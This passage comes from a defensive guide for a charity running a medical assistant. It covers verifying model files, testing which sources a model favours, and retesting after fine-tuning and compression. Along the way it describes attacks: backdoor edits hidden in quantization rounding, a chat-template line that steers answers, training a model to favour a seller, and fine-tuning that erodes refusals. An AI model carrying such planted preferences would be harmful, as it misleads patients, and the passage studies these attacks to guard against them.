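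The comparison is only as reliable as the expected digest. Tanveer points out that a checksum that arrives with a malicious file does not show that the file is harmless. An uploader who steered the medical model before publishing it can post an accurate digest, and an intruder who takes over the uploader's account can replace both the file and the digest. The charity should get the digest through a separate channel, such as the publisher's own website, and keep its copy of the digest off the server that holds the model. It should also repeat the comparison whenever the assistant starts, because Microsoft's weight-editing attack needed only access to stored files.

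### What a signature proves

A hash identifies a file but not its maker. To sign a file, a publisher combines its hash with a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed that hash.

Sigstore, a framework for signing software, connects signatures to accounts. In the process *Sentry* (2025) describes, the signer proves an identity through a login service, and a public log records the identity and the signature. The user recomputes the model's hash and checks it against both. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing specification applies this approach to a whole model folder by hashing each file and signing the list of hashes.

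A valid signature on a steered model proves only who signed it, and it doesn't prove even that if the signing key may have been stolen. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that a valid signature cannot distinguish an authorised key from one that an attacker has extracted. The article is referring to keys inside computer chips, but the same is true of a publisher's key on a stolen laptop. The standard it describes, OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, keeps weights encrypted until a customer's hardware meets the developer's conditions. This protects the developer's property but would not help a customer find out whether the model favours a supplement seller.

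A signature also covers only the files on the signed list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and auxiliary files, which people often modify afterwards. A chat template is text that arranges the user's question and the deployer's instructions into the form the model expects. Someone could presumably add a line to it telling the model to prefer one website, and that line would enter every conversation while the signature on the weights remained valid. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attacks in that study, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

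### Who signs models and who checks

Some large publishers do sign their models. NVIDIA says it signs every model in its NIM microservices, which are packaged models that customers run themselves. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), the company also uses the Open Source Security Foundation's specification for the models in its NGC catalogue.

A signature protects users only if someone checks it, and checking lags behind signing because people still have to verify downloaded models manually. A tool for Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across many servers, can check a model's signature before a service starts, and Red Hat includes the tool in a commercial product. An administrator still has to label the services that need the check. The charity's volunteer would probably have to run the check by hand.

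The share of models on public hubs that carry signatures is unclear. Hugging Face has more than 2 million models, and Help Net Security says many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance about a model's origin, training data or later changes. A deployer choosing a specialist model from an individual uploader will probably find no signature.

Model inventories record more of the history. CycloneDX ML-BOM is a machine-readable list of a model's components, similar to a parts list for software. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, goes further by recording hashes of the original weights, the compressed file and the tool that compressed them. Liu and Tsai (2026) examined both in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* and found that neither requires enough detail for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly. Inventories also rely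 on the person who fills them in to report honestly.

### Files that run code, and what scanners miss

Developers have often distributed models as Pickle files, a Python format that can run arbitrary code when someone opens the file. Attackers have hidden malicious programs in such files. The charity should refuse Pickle files, because code running on its server could alter the search index, the logs or the weights after every other check had passed. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches with 35 Members* explains that Safetensors, another format for weights, was designed to avoid this danger. Hugging Face has given Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after a widely used machine-learning library.

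The safetensors format makes a weight file safer to open, but it doesn't affect what the model learned. A model trained to prefer a supplement seller can be saved in this format like any other. The download may also include scripts, which the format doesn't make safe.

Automated scanners check repositories for malicious code and other known signs of tampering. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* relays a March 2025 statement that Microsoft's model service also scans for backdoors. The statement covers prominent models, so an obscure medical fine-tune might not be scanned this way. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, warn that "repository-level scanning should not be treated as a guarantee of safety". Scanning is even less reliable against source steering, because a planted preference contains no suspicious code to recognise,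 so finding it takes behavioural tests and inspection of the weights.

### Why a compressed copy is hard to verify

A developer signs the full-precision weights, but somebody else usually makes the compressed 4-bit file that people run, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The person who made the file can sign it, but as Liu and Tsai point out, that signature would be equally valid if the file contained a backdoor. To show that the file is a faithful copy, somebody has to compress the original weights again in the same way and compare the digests of the two files.

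They checked how many popular files come with enough information for an outsider to do this. Their sample was the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Of the 198 that contained model files, none recorded enough. For 148 of them, the full-precision weights and calibration data were obtainable, at least in principle, but there was no complete record of the software version and computing environment. Ordinary software does much better. Rebuilding produces identical files for over 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system.

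The environment matters because it affects rounding. This type of compression stores weights in small blocks and approximates each weight as a small whole number multiplied by a shared scale. The program searches for the scale that loses the least information. Some builds calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. When two scales are almost equally good, that tiny difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore the stored numbers.

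Legitimate copies of the same model can therefore differ, and an attacker can hide edits among those differences. Liu and Tsai calculated that, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 2 million small, scattered edits could pass as ordinary variation if the verifier did not know which environment had produced the file. They also made targeted edits to the numbers for a single word fragment. In two of three tests the model produced the word they wanted, completing "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", while every edit stayed below their detection threshold. They promoted ordinary words, but a publisher's name is also made of word fragments. Checking a random sample of the file would not help much, because rechecking a tenth of it would find a single altered block only one time in ten.

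Compressed model files can often be rebuilt exactly once the missing details are known. In a trial on eight files from one publisher, the model cards gave enough information to reproduce the weights of only one. After the researchers supplied a compiler setting and the list of number formats used in different parts of the model, seven matched exactly on standard PC processors. The researchers could not recreate the calibration file, which records which weights matter most. Using their own version changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in a small model, so publishers need to release the original file and its hash. Turning off the combined multiply-and-add removed the differences between machines for the main 4-bit format, with almost no loss of quality, but llama.cpp does not turn it off by default.

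These checks show only that the compression was faithful. If the full-precision model favours a seller, an exact rebuild of the compressed model will too, and it will also reproduce any planted behaviour that compression activates.

### What the charity can accept, rebuild or reject

Suppose the base model carries its developer's signature, the medical fine-tune has none, and the charity has been running a third party's compressed copy. The base model's signature does not cover the medical version, because fine-tuning changed the weights and the hashes no longer match. The signature is useful only if the charity goes back to the base model.

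The charity should reject the compressed copy and make its own from the full-precision medical model, which llama.cpp can do on an ordinary processor. This takes far less effort than trying to reconstruct a stranger's settings, and it removes one unknown party from the supply chain.

The medical fine-tune is harder to check because the charity cannot repeat the training without the uploader's data and settings. It can ask the uploader for a digest and the training data, and whether the medical changes exist as a separate adapter. The charity could apply such an adapter to the signed base and remove it if problems appeared. Tanveer notes that this separation can aid inspection, though the adapter needs checking too.

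If the uploader does not answer, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording the unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. This lets the charity use the model but makes someone responsible for the risk. A useful entry includes the file's digest, what could not be verified, who accepted the risk and when it will be reviewed. The two companies also advise watching for changes to the repositories that distribute a model, and the charity can find the pages to watch in the lineage record.

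It would be safer for the charity to drop the medical version and train the signed base model on its own past replies and medical texts it has chosen. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, and the charity should measure by how much before deciding, because the unknown uploader's training may improve accuracy less than the charity would expect from a model labeled "medical".

| Part | What the charity can establish | Decision |
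|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer signed these exact files | Accept |
| Medical fine-tune | Which file it is and, probably, its parent; not what the training added | Record an open risk, or replace it with training on the base |
| Third party's compressed copy | Which file it is, but not whether it matches the medical model | Reject and compress again |
| Chat template | Whether it matches the one in the base developer's signed release | Use the signed one if it fits; otherwise read every line |
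| Charity's own adapter | Who trained it and on which replies | Keep the examples and retrain it on the chosen model |

After assembling the new version, the charity should hash and sign the complete folder, including the template and the adapter. The next volunteer who maintains the assistant can then tell whether anyone has changed the folder.

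## Measuring which sources a model favours

Once the charity has established which files it is running, it can measure how much the model's answers depend on who makes a claim. Two studies from 2026 measured this directly, so they are more relevant to source steering than the experiments with planted drugs and advertisements. They provide a method and describe how models ordinarily behave, but neither tested a deliberately steered model, so they don't show that the method would catch an attacker.

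### A baseline without names

A model that sides with a hospital against a shop may be responding to the hospital's name, but it may also have learned in training that the hospital's claim is true, or it may favour whichever option comes first. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the name by asking a model each question with and without the sources.

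Each question comes with two short tables about the same person, product or building. The tables agree on everything except one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model has to answer with the letter A or B. Instead of reading a written reply, the researchers take the probabilities that the model assigns to the two letters and rescale them to add up to one. If C is the prompt without names, and C′ is the same prompt with source x named on table A and source y on table B, the source preference for that pair is:

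SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

A positive value means that adding the names moved the model toward x's claim. The researchers compare two kinds of source, such as newspapers and private individuals, by averaging SP over many pairs of conflicting claims.

Schuster and colleagues also present every pair in both orders, because many models favour the first or second option regardless of its content. Averaging over the two orders cancels most of this bias. Models with a stronger bias tended to show weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4), so the researchers consider their estimates conservative.

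The formula works best when the baseline, P(A | C), is near 0.5. If a model already gives answer A a probability of 98%, naming a reliable source for A can add at most two percentage points, so a strong preference for that source would look weak.

### Why the facts and the sources are fictional

Invented facts keep the baseline near the middle because a model cannot have already learned them. The researchers started with 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other entities from NeoQA, an existing collection, and changed one detail at a time. They shifted most numbers by up to 20% and exact dates by up to a year, and replaced details such as professions with plausible alternatives. One researcher checked all the alternatives by hand. This process produced 7,440 conflict pairs.

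The sources were fictional too. Newspaper names combined familiar kinds of titles with invented towns, and government agencies had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights". Social media users had random handles, and private individuals had common American names, excluding any full name with its own Wikipedia page. Using invented newspapers shows how a model treats newspapers in general, without the influence of a real paper's politics and reputation.

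Two checks suggest that the materials worked as intended. At least 98% of the time, the models identified what kind of source an invented name referred to. When no sources were named, they chose the altered detail 48.7% to 53.6% of the time, so the false versions were about as believable as the originals.

Fictional sources have a serious drawback for a deployer, because a test with invented shops might not reveal that somebody had trained the charity's medical model to favour a particular supplement seller. The charity should keep the invented facts but run the test twice, once with invented sources and once with the real hospitals, health services and shops that its search engine returns. The first run would show any general preference for shops, and the second could show a preference for a particular shop.

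### What thirteen open-weight models preferred

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. All of them preferred a claim with a named source to one labelled as having no source available. When both claims had sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals (named people and social media users). Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

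The ranking does not show the large differences in strength between preferences. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, moved 29.6 percentage points toward a government claim when the rival claim had no source, but only 3.4 points when the rival claim came from a social media user. A deployer needs to know the size of a preference as well as its direction, because an innocent change to the model could easily erase a preference of a few points.

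All the models also tended to side with newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. To check that the models weren't just reacting to large numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. An attacker who controls a page could presumably exploit the preference for popular sources by printing an inflated readership figure on the page, without changing the model's weights.

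The models had no good reason to choose either claim, so Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the charity's model, gave this option an average probability of 1.5% without source names and 1.8% with them. Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59.4% and 45.8%, respectively. Eleven of the 13 models still ranked the sources in the same order, so the preferences did not come from forcing the models to choose.

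Given these results, the charity can expect an open-weight model to favour government health services, and this leaning is no sign of tampering. It would be more suspicious if the medical version had lost it. A higher-ranked source is not necessarily more correct, though. Schuster and colleagues point out that lobbying can capture institutions and that individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account.

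### Asking a model which sources it trusts

Asking a model which of two sources is more credible is much easier than measuring its behaviour, but the answer does not always match the source it favours when resolving conflicts. Schuster and colleagues compared the two for 15 contrasts between sources across 13 models, giving 195 cases. In 139 of them, the stated preference pointed the same way as the model's behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38, it pointed the opposite way. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

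Khan and colleagues found a similar gap with real organisations. They asked twelve models to rank pairs of news outlets by journalistic standards. Separately, they showed the models two stories on the same topic, each labelled with a different outlet's name, and asked which was better. They then calculated the percentage of comparisons each outlet won. If a model ignored the names, every outlet would win about half the time, so the standard deviation of these percentages measures how strongly the model discriminates between outlets.

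| Model and set of outlets | Spread when asked about outlets | Spread when choosing stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, US political news | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek's version, US political news | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, world news | 28.7 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek's version, world news | 7.2 | 0.6 |

DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of Llama still expressed clear opinions about American outlets but largely ignored their names when choosing between stories. A deployer who only asked it for opinions would greatly overestimate how much an outlet's name affects its choices. A model that treats every outlet alike gives no advantage to reliable ones, so this even-handedness is not necessarily an improvement.

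An attacker could exploit the gap by training a model to praise hospitals when asked about credibility but side with the seller when a hospital's page and the seller's page conflict. No one has reported such a model, but the charity loses little by treating the model's stated opinions of sources as secondary evidence and judging it mainly by which sources it sides with.

### Real news stories with the names swapped

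In the AllSides experiment, models picked one of three articles from outlets on the left, centre and right. Khan and colleagues also measured a baseline here by hiding the outlets' names, so that models saw only the titles and text. They then showed the names, and in three further conditions swapped the names between two of the political groups without changing the articles. They varied the order of the articles throughout.

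A model that picks fewer right-leaning articles because of how they are written would also do so with the outlet names hidden, so comparing the conditions separates this bias from bias based on the names. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist perspectives to some extent without names, and showing the names increased the skew. When the researchers swapped the names, the shifts matched the rankings of outlets from the earlier experiment with paired stories, so a controlled test can predict behaviour on real articles.

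The instruction that failed to remove these preferences told the models to set aside preconceived notions about news sources and to consider whether each article gave a well-rounded view and backed up its claims. The charity should still include its system's real instructions in the test, because they may change the result in either direction.

Two other findings affect how the charity should write its questions. First, preferences depend on the subject for shops as well as for journals. Models chose the electronics retailer BestBuy 51% of the time for groceries and 97% for electronics. A test about news or biographies would therefore be a poor guide to how a model weighs sources on drug interactions. Second, preferences depend on the form of the name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was given the name, but in only 53% when it was given the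 organisation's X handle. If the charity's software shows the model web addresses instead of organisation names, the test has to use web addresses too.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues next tested whether repetition could make a model favour a weak source. They compared one government source with social media users in three arrangements and measured how far the preference shifted from the original one-against-one comparison.

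| Arrangement | Average change | Preferred claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two users make the same claim in separate tables | 33.9 points | The users' claim |
| Two users appear together at the top of one table | 6.2 points | The government's claim |
| One user's table appears twice | 30.0 points | The user's claim |

The number of people supporting a claim had little effect when the claim appeared once. Printing the same text twice reversed the preference, even though no one else had endorsed it. The repeated table was also preferred when it had no source.

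The researchers added an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect but reliably restored the original ranking only in the largest Llama model. Susceptibility to repetition matters for anyone who retrieves pages from the open web, where flooding a search index with copies of a claim is a known tactic. It also affects the measurement. If the charity's test questions contain the hospital's warning once and the seller's reassurance twice, the result will mostly reflect repetition, so each claim must appear only once.

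Training worked better than instructions. Schuster and colleagues kept a frozen copy of Gemma-3-4B as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", through a LoRA adapter. The teacher always saw each table once. The student sometimes saw the same prompt (U) and sometimes a version with one table repeated (R), and training pushed its answers toward the teacher's in both cases. The quantity to minimise was:

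L = λ · D(teacher on U, student on U) + (1 − λ) · D(teacher on U, student on R)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second trains it to ignore the copy. With λ = 0.2, the second term had four times the weight of the first. A short final stage used only the first term to recover preferences that the training had weakened.

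When a government claim faced a repeated claim with no source, the adapter cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept about 72.5% of its ordinary preference for the government claim, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the rival claim came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%. Because the adapter had been trained only on newspapers and private individuals, these results suggest that it learned something about repetition in general.

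Those figures come from one small model and reflect the combined effect of the training and an instruction to assess credibility. Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the remedy would work on ordinary documents, where a repeated claim is rarely an exact copy.

One training run in the experiment took less than an hour on a single graphics card and substantially changed how an open-weight model resolved conflicts between sources. Even without repetition, the preference for government over social media rose from 3.4 points to 9.1, though the added instruction may explain some of that. An attacker who wanted a model to favour a supplement seller could use much the same procedure with a different teacher. This is an inference, but it is based on an experiment about source choice rather than tone or advertising.

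### A worked example for the charity

Suppose the charity writes a question about an invented trial of turmeric capsules. Claim A is that the trial found more bleeding, and claim B is that it found no difference. In the version of the question that names sources, a hospital makes claim A and a supplement seller makes claim B. The charity runs the question twice on both the original model and the medical version, once with each claim listed first. The hypothetical numbers below are the probabilities that each model assigns to claim A.

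| Condition | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| No names, hospital's claim first | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| No names, hospital's claim second | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| **Average without names** | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| Names shown, hospital's claim first | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Names shown, hospital's claim second | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| **Average with names** | **0.68** | **0.41** |
| **Source preference** | **+0.18** | **−0.09** |

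In the original model, naming the sources moves the answer from 0.50 to 0.68, a preference of +0.18 for the hospital. In the modified model, it moves the answer from 0.50 to 0.41, a preference of −0.09, which favours the seller. The shift between the models is −0.09 − 0.18 = −0.27.

Comparing the modified model with the original shows that a poor preference has replaced a sound one. If the charity had tested only the modified model, it might have dismissed −0.09 as a slight quirk. Testing only the order in which the hospital comes first would also have been misleading, because the modified model still gives the hospital's claim a probability of 0.52 in that order.

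The charity needs to ask enough questions to rule out chance. If the shift varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin of error is about ±0.18 with 20 questions and about ±0.06 with 200. A shift of −0.27 would be detectable with either set, but a shift of −0.10 would be detectable only with the larger one. Schuster and colleagues addressed this problem by resampling their results 10,000 times and reporting only findings that were statistically significant in at least 10 of the 13 models.

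The average can also hide steering on a narrow topic. Suppose five of the 200 questions are about blood thinners and the preference shifts by −0.80 on those alone. The overall average moves by only −0.02, well within the margin of error. The charity should therefore write a batch of questions for each subject where a bad source could hurt someone, and report each batch separately.

### What a choice between A and B leaves out

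The source preference score comes from a multiple-choice test, but the charity's assistant writes paragraphs with links. It might repeat the hospital's warning accurately and put the seller's link beneath it. It would score well on the test because it resolved the conflict correctly, but its answer would still direct the reader to the seller's shop. The assistant could also leave the warning until its last sentence, or provide links for the seller's claims but not the hospital's.

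Rescaling the probabilities of A and B also hides cases where the model would choose neither. If a model gives 2% to A, 2% to B and the rest to some other reply, rescaling makes it look evenly divided between the two claims. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that written answers and step-by-step reasoning could produce different results from theirs.

The charity needs a second test that counts which sources the model cites in complete answers and checks whether those sources support the sentences they are attached to. Either measure alone can mislead. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) broke the AI-written summaries above Google's search results into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. Whether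 a claim had support was largely independent of the quality of its source, so a model can cite excellent websites for claims that those websites do not support.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) combined the two measures in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. They tested four hosted assistants on 100 debunked claims about health, climate, politics and other subjects, rated the websites the assistants cited, and used a language model to judge whether the cited text supported each statement.

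| Assistant, late 2025 | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Statements with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% |

GPT-5 had the smallest share of credible sources but the second-highest share of supported statements, and Qwen Chat had nearly the reverse, so a single score would be inadequate. These results can't be used to rank the underlying models, because the products are hosted systems with different search engines and have changed since they were tested. Rare failures can also be severe. When Qwen Chat cited at least one low-credibility source, around 60% of the factual statements in that answer rested on such sources.

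### Building the citation test

The charity should begin with questions that the public asks and save a fixed set of five pages for each one, including a reliable medical page and a commercial page. The original and modified models then receive the same instructions and pages, with the page order varied in the same way for both. Because the pages are fixed, the search engine can't explain any difference between the models. A separate run with live search is still worthwhile, because a steered model might write queries that return more shops.

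The measure should be the number of answers that cite a source divided by the number for which its page was available. Suppose a seller's page is available for 200 questions. If the original model cites it in 18 answers and the modified model in 62, the rates are 9% and 31%. The charity can then swap the names on the hospital's and the seller's pages, as Khan and colleagues did with news articles. If the modified model now favours the hospital's text under the seller's name, it is responding to the name. If it still favours the seller's text, it is responding to something in the writing.

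Published credibility ratings are unlikely to be enough to show which sources a model favours. Vykopal and colleagues relied mainly on Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates about 8,000 websites, and excluded unrated sites from their credibility shares. A small supplement shop would probably have no rating, so a model that cited it constantly could still get a perfect credibility score. The charity should write its own categories, such as health services, journals, patient groups and shops, and assign every page to one before it sees any of the model's answers.

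The questions should also vary in wording. Vykopal and colleagues wrote some prompts as a sceptic checking a claim and others as a believer looking for confirmation. GPT-4o's share of low-credibility sources was 1.8% for the sceptic and 2.7% for the believer, a difference that could be chance. But many people will ask the charity where they can read that turmeric is safe, and a steered model might answer them differently from sceptics.

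The charity divides each answer into single claims and checks whether the page cited for each claim supports it, contradicts it or does not address it. The charity should also record claims without links and note whose page they came from. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a 2026 survey of techniques for getting websites into AI answers, recommends recording the tone of each mention too, since an answer may cite a source to criticise it. A link to the seller beneath the words "this shop's claim is wrong" should not count as promotion.

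A language model can do the first round of checking, but people need to review a sample. *GANDR* (2026), which concerns legal answers, compares an automatic checker with two people with legal training, who labelled 148 claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. The checker caught 87.5% of the claims that the people considered questionable, and the people agreed with 80.2% of its warnings. The checker had trouble with statements that something does not exist, for which there may be no page to cite. This could be a problem for the charity, because a supplement seller would like the model to write sentences such as "there is no known interaction".

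The checking model may also have source preferences, so the charity should remove organisation names from the pages before the check. The human reviewers should read whole answers alongside the pages, because a checker that sees only a list of extracted claims will miss a warning that the answer omitted. They should also look for missing context about the source. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) distinguishes between a citation that supports an answer's words and an answer that preserves a material relationship. For the charity, an answer might quote a page on turmeric accurately but omit that the page's owner sells turmeric capsules.

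## Retesting after fine-tuning, merging or compression

The charity will change its model at least twice before the public uses it, first by training it on past replies and then by compressing it. It may later merge in an adapter made by a stranger. After each change, earlier measurements of which sources the model prefers are out of date.

Customised models are often easier to manipulate than the models they came from, and the training data seems to matter most. Training on harmful material can ruin a model's safeguards. Harmless material usually weakens them a little, and a few customised models turn out safer than the originals. Most of this evidence concerns refusal of harmful requests. There is less evidence on how customisation changes a model's use of outside claims, and some of it is encouraging.

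### How harmless training weakens earlier training

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, in a stage called post-training. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights to minimise a quantity such as:

L = −(1/n) · Σ log P(answer | question)

The sum covers only the n new examples. If the charity's past replies include no examples of refusing a request or rejecting an unreliable page, nothing in L rewards the model for keeping those habits. Training may leave them intact, or it may damage them because doing so makes the new answers slightly more probable.

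*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) collects several proposed explanations from earlier research, including three that could all be true at once. One is that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer. A model that begins with an apology will probably go on to refuse, but the charity's replies all begin by helping, so training on them makes a helpful opening more likely for every request. Another is that the changes that make a model more useful partly conflict with those that keep it safe. There is also evidence that a model behaves safely only while its weights stay within a limited region around their original values, and even a small change can move them outside it.

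Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety often enough that *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as its example of degraded safety. The harmless datasets include school mathematics and medical research questions. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and also found that harmless training made them more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. However, they tried many training settings for each model and reported the most harmful result that left its ability mostly intact, so a deployer who picks one ordinary setting would probably see less weakening.

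They also found that some unmodified models complied with harmful requests much more readily than others. The charity should therefore test its candidate base models before training any of them.

### Attack rates by subject of the training data

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) measured how several kinds of training data affected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model the same size as the charity's. They trained a separate adapter on each dataset, then used three automatic methods to search for wording that gets a harmful request past the model's safeguards. The table gives the average success rate of those attacks, the success rate of harmful requests sent without special wording, and the score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam.

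| Training data | Automatic attacks | Plain harmful requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% | 17.00% | 68.01 |
| General instructions | 20.4% | 17.50% | 67.88 |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% | 17.00% | 68.12 |
| Law | 21.7% | 17.50% | 68.06 |
| Cyber security | 21.7% | 17.75% | 67.98 |
| Harmful requests, first set | 42.5% | 57.00% | 67.12 |
| Harmful requests, second set | 61.7% | 62.25% | 66.53 |

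The harmless datasets raised the attack success rate by only 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points, in a small test. The published rates correspond to 80 requests, so the largest increase for any one attack on the legal and cyber security models, from 13.8% to 18.8%, is four more successes. Plain harmful requests worked about as often as before. With one of the attack methods, the success rates for Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 7B also changed by about one point or less after harmless training.

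The light training may have limited the damage. The legal and cyber security datasets had about 500 examples each, and Pandey and colleagues stopped training when the model's error on the examples reached a fixed level. A deployer who trains for longer on more examples could see more damage.

The last two rows of the table show that normal benchmarks do not reveal lost safeguards. The second harmful dataset more than tripled the success of the attacks, yet MMLU fell by only 1.5 points, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75.66 to 76.57. These benchmarks test whether a model can answer harmless questions correctly. They contain no harmful requests or untrustworthy pages, so a model can lose all its safeguards and still score as well as before.

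Pandey and colleagues also looked for features of the training data that predict vulnerability, and found that models trained on more toxic text were easier to attack. They had only six datasets, two of them deliberately harmful, so the pattern may not hold among harmless ones. Reading through its past replies before training on them would still take the charity little effort.

### Models that strangers have already customised

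The charity got its medical model from someone whose methods it does not know. Han and Takahashi audited public models of this kind, and their results vary more than those from controlled experiments. In the Llama-3.2-1B family, eight versions scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. One of the eight was Meta's raw model, which never received that training and scored 17.5 points lower. The other seven scored about 3.1 points lower on average.

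Individual versions also differed widely from the averages. One, Vikhr-Instruct, scored 6.2 points higher on safety than Meta's own version. Another, altered to remove refusals, lost only 1.9 points, less than one trained on programming. Either the alteration barely worked or the safety score leaves out much of what matters in models this small. Variants of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B lost no safety on average. Their main problem was refusing more harmless requests, which would be a nuisance for a charity that gets questions about drug doses.

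Unlike the models that Pandey and colleagues trained, these Llama variants lost an average of 9.5 points on general tests. A deployer who ran an ordinary benchmark would have noticed the change, but the benchmark would have been a poor guide to safety. One model trained to call software functions lost 8.7 points of general ability and 1.1 points of safety, while Vikhr-Instruct lost 5.4 points of general ability and became safer.

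### Training on cyber security data

Security falls much further when the training data contains attacks. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models on 54,928 examples about cyber security, then tested them with adversarial prompts and scored them from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). Every model's score fell in every category. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.95 to 0.15 for resisting prompt injection and from 0.95 to 0.25 for avoiding misinformation, which includes unsupported claims.

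Meanwhile, the models became better at cyber security. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a 10,000-question exam rose from 71.25% to 88.50%. A buyer who judged the model by that exam would have chosen the customised version, along with its weaknesses.

In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025), the same researchers repeated the assessment on four models with a different testing tool. After fine-tuning, Mistral 7B failed 68.7% of the prompt injection tests, up from 9.1%. Because the two tools' results agree, the earlier findings are unlikely to be just a scoring error.

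These studies do not show that specialist training is dangerous by itself. The researchers deliberately included phishing campaigns, malware and other malicious material, and did not train a comparison model on the harmless examples alone. They also trained their models far more intensively than Pandey and colleagues, whose 476 cyber security examples did little damage. The charity's replies about medicines and side effects are closer to Pandey and colleagues' case, provided that nobody has added more harmful material.

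### Compression and merging

Compression can leave a model's average score almost unchanged while altering many of its individual answers. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) report in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that typically around 10% of test answers switch between right and wrong when a model is optimised to cut its running costs. If 100 of 1,000 answers change, 54 from right to wrong and 46 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points.

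In one test, Kübler and colleagues compressed the attention calculations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its stored results for text it had already read. Accuracy fell by only 0.79% over several datasets, but they calculated that the probability of such a result by chance was about 1 in 59,000. They did not measure citations. However, in a system with retrieval, the text already read includes the fetched pages, so this kind of compression could plausibly affect how the model uses them.

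Mild compression may do no measurable harm. A large evaluation found one common 8-bit method to be effectively lossless. The charity's file has only 4 bits per weight, so the charity cannot rely on that finding.

Merging has a less predictable effect. If two models descend from the same base weights W, and their training added D₁ and D₂, then averaging them gives:

½(W + D₁) + ½(W + D₂) = W + ½D₁ + ½D₂

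Averaging two models' weights equally halves the changes from each model's training, but the effect on behaviour may not halve. A preference for a supplement seller might almost vanish or stay as strong as before, because a model's choice of source can switch from one page to another at some threshold. When Dong and colleagues merged a poisoned adapter with a popular one, the attacker's keywords became more likely to appear.

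In a defensive experiment, Han and Takahashi took a direction associated with safe behaviour from the original model and added it to the customised Llama models as a LoRA adapter with an inner width of one, the smallest possible. Safety rose by about 8.5 points on average, more than the models had lost. An adapter of the same size from an unknown source could shift a model just as far in some other direction.

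### Whether lost refusals predict worse choices of source

There are good reasons to expect a model that becomes less careful about harmful requests after fine-tuning to become less careful about unreliable pages too. Fine-tuning on examples that contain neither does nothing to reinforce caution about them. Developers also shape both behaviours in post-training, as the next experiment shows, so later training might undo both. A model that gives in to manipulative prompts may do the same with manipulative web pages. The cyber security models also lost resistance to misinformation along with everything else.

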